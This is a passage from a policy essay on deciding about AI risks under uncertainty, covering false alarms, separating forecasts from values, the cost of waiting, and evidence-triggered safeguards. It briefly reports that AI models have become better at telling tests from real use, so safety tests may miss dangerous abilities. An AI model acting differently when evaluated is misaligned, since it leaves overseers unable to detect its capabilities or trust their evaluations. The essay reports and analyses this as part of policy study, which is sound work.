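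The evidence from real warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. But *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that false alarms had little effect on whether South Carolina residents left home when the next hurricane approached.

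In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not yet release the full version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode when AI companies warn about a new model. But delaying a research model by nine months did little harm, so even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified the decision.

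### Keeping estimates separate from values

Forecasters might report a lower probability than they believe because they worry about false alarms, or a higher one because they worry about disasters. Roulston and Smith advise against both. If forecasters publish their honest probabilities, they don't have to guess how much each user would lose or how many false alarms each would accept.

Tetlock and Mellers make a similar case for intelligence agencies and describe what happens otherwise. After an agency misses a threat, critics demand more warnings, so it lowers its threshold for issuing them. It then gives more false alarms, gains a reputation for crying wolf, and raises the threshold again until it misses another threat. Critics blamed American agencies for failing to foresee the attacks of September 2001, and soon afterward for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency can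 go through this cycle, exchanging one kind of error for the other, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

They recommend scoring analysts with a neutral measure such as the Brier score, which penalizes a probability that is too high as much as one that is equally too low. Analysts who exaggerate a threat to get attention will then score worse over time. Elected officials could separately choose a weighted score that reflects how much worse they think it is to miss a threat than to raise a false alarm. A politician who believes that even a 1 percent chance of an attack is intolerable should defend that view in public and leave the analysts' estimate at 1 percent.

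Separating the forecast from the threshold for acting also prevents people from counting the same caution twice. Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI disaster has a 3 percent chance, but reports 9 percent to be safe. A ministry that prepares at 5 percent has already accounted for its fear of a disaster in that threshold, so the inflated forecast leads it to pay for preparations that a 3 percent chance does not justify. An agency with a threshold of 1 percent gains nothing, because it would have prepared anyway.

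Separating values from estimates is politically difficult. Tetlock and Mellers admit that few politicians want to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing a radioactive bomb in an American city. The popular answer is to tolerate no misses, which taken literally means accepting unlimited false alarms. Officials may prefer vague forecasts that let them avoid the question. This explains well why governments resist the separation, but it does little to justify mixing values into the estimates.

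### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", because AI's abilities can change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. In the key findings of the January 2025 edition, Bengio and his co-writers warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible".

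A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and may even be harmful, while waiting can leave society vulnerable to serious harm. This edition makes acting early sound worse than the previous one did, and its summary of the dilemma omits the earlier statement that mitigation might become impossible. Both editions avoid recommending policies, so neither says which danger is greater.

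Other people do take sides. Bengio, Hinton and others argued in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that governments should prepare before such systems exist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, worry more that limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies would reduce competition, concentrate power and make society less able to cope when something goes wrong. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, was concerned about lost benefits. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council quoted him saying that his biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough" of it.

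The disagreement depends heavily on whether late preparation would still work. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss model to this kind of choice, which turns on the advantage of acting now and on how much better the next forecast will be. Suppose an event has an 8.6 percent chance, preparing now costs 1, and the loss is 20. In a year, new evidence will show for certain whether the event is coming, and preparing then will cost 1.5. If r is the chance that it will be too late by then, the expected cost of waiting is:

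0.086 × [20r + 1.5(1 − r)]

This is below 1 when r is below about 55 percent. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when the probability is above the threshold for preparing. But if the event's probability were 20 percent, waiting would be worse once r exceeded 19 percent. Waiting is also less attractive if next year's evidence will be unclear, as evidence about AI often is.

Both sides can point to harm that nobody could undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, nobody can recall the copies. A ban on driverless cars can also do lasting harm, because lifting it later would not heal the people hurt in the meantime. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars have already avoided hundreds of injury crashes. But the harm from a ban stops growing once a government lifts it, whereas losing control of AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.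 The case for acting early is therefore strongest for a few extreme dangers, and much weaker for ordinary uses such as software that ranks job applicants.

### The White House claim that policy need not change

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council suggested a way around this disagreement. It concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It reasoned that the best preparation for extreme risks was to work on existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term ones.

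The threshold rule shows when the council's claim holds. In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12 percent. Both should support a measure that would remove the whole risk if it costs less than 0.12 percent of the loss, and neither should if it costs more than 20 percent. The council's claim is true in both cases but false for costs in between, where the two should disagree. It is also true of a measure whose other benefits, such as better computer security, cover its cost.

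Most of the sensible measures in 2016 were cheap or had other benefits. No system then came close to general intelligence, so an official who feared superintelligence would have had little to license or restrict. The council was therefore largely right about which kinds of policy to adopt.

The council's case was weaker on how much of each policy to adopt. By the percentile rule, a government that thought extreme outcomes more likely, or more harmful to underestimate, should have spent more on safety research and expert staff. Two governments could therefore have adopted the council's list of policies and sensibly given them very different budgets. Safety research and expert staff both take years to produce results, so governments should have started on them well before they were needed.

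The claim has also become less true over time. By late 2026, serious proposals included pausing training and giving governments the power to block a model. Someone who thinks superintelligence may be near has good reason to support either measure, while someone who thinks the fear is baseless would see only drawbacks. No list of general precautions could satisfy both people.

### Measures that are cheap under either error

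Monitoring is the easiest measure to defend, because it costs little and can show which error a government is making. But it is useful only if its findings could change a decision. If an agency prepares once its estimate passes 5 percent, a study that could move the estimate from 2 to 9 percent is valuable, while one that could only move it from 20 to 30 percent would not affect whether the agency prepares. The council's plan for monitoring milestones did not link findings to decisions.

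A government can agree in advance which results will lead to which actions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risks shows how this might work. The median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched leading virologists on a test. The experts thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and putting safeguards in AI models could reduce the higher figure to 0.4 percent. Each year, those measures would then be worth up to 1.1 percent of the expected loss from such an epidemic. If they cost half a percent of that loss a year, they would be worth adopting only after AI passed the test, because before then they could prevent at most 0.3 percent. A government could have prepared the rules and brought them into force when OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025.

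Agreed triggers have already had some effect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted without proof of the danger, as a low threshold requires.

Triggers can also fail when they are needed. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. Most of the companies' commitments are voluntary. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is when the competitive pressure to do so would be strongest.

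Bengio and his colleagues explain that some frameworks impose precautions when evidence of danger appears, while others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. An ambiguous test result lets the release go ahead under the first kind of rule and stops it under the second. Governments should choose between these defaults according to which mistake would be harder to repair, and the answer may differ between a hiring tool and a model that can design viruses.

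Rules that officials can easily revise reduce the harm from acting too early. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation planned to let automated vehicles do more as evidence of their safety accumulated, and to update its guidance routinely. Uuk defends the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models on similar grounds, though he accepts that critics doubt whether a voluntary code can be relied on so heavily. Easy revision also has drawbacks. Companies may put off spending on compliance if they expect the rules to change, and lobbyists can weaken a flexible rule as easily as officials can strengthen it. An expiry date helps keep a rule from becoming entrenched, because its supporters have to make the case for it again.

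Being able to revise a rule does not help when a decision made under it cannot be reversed. A regulator can shorten a three-month delay before a company publishes a model's weights, but cannot recall the copies once the weights are public. If officials are unsure whether such a model is dangerous, a short delay for testing leaves them able to release the model or withhold it. An indefinite delay amounts to withholding it, because researchers and small companies that need the model go without it for as long as the delay lasts.
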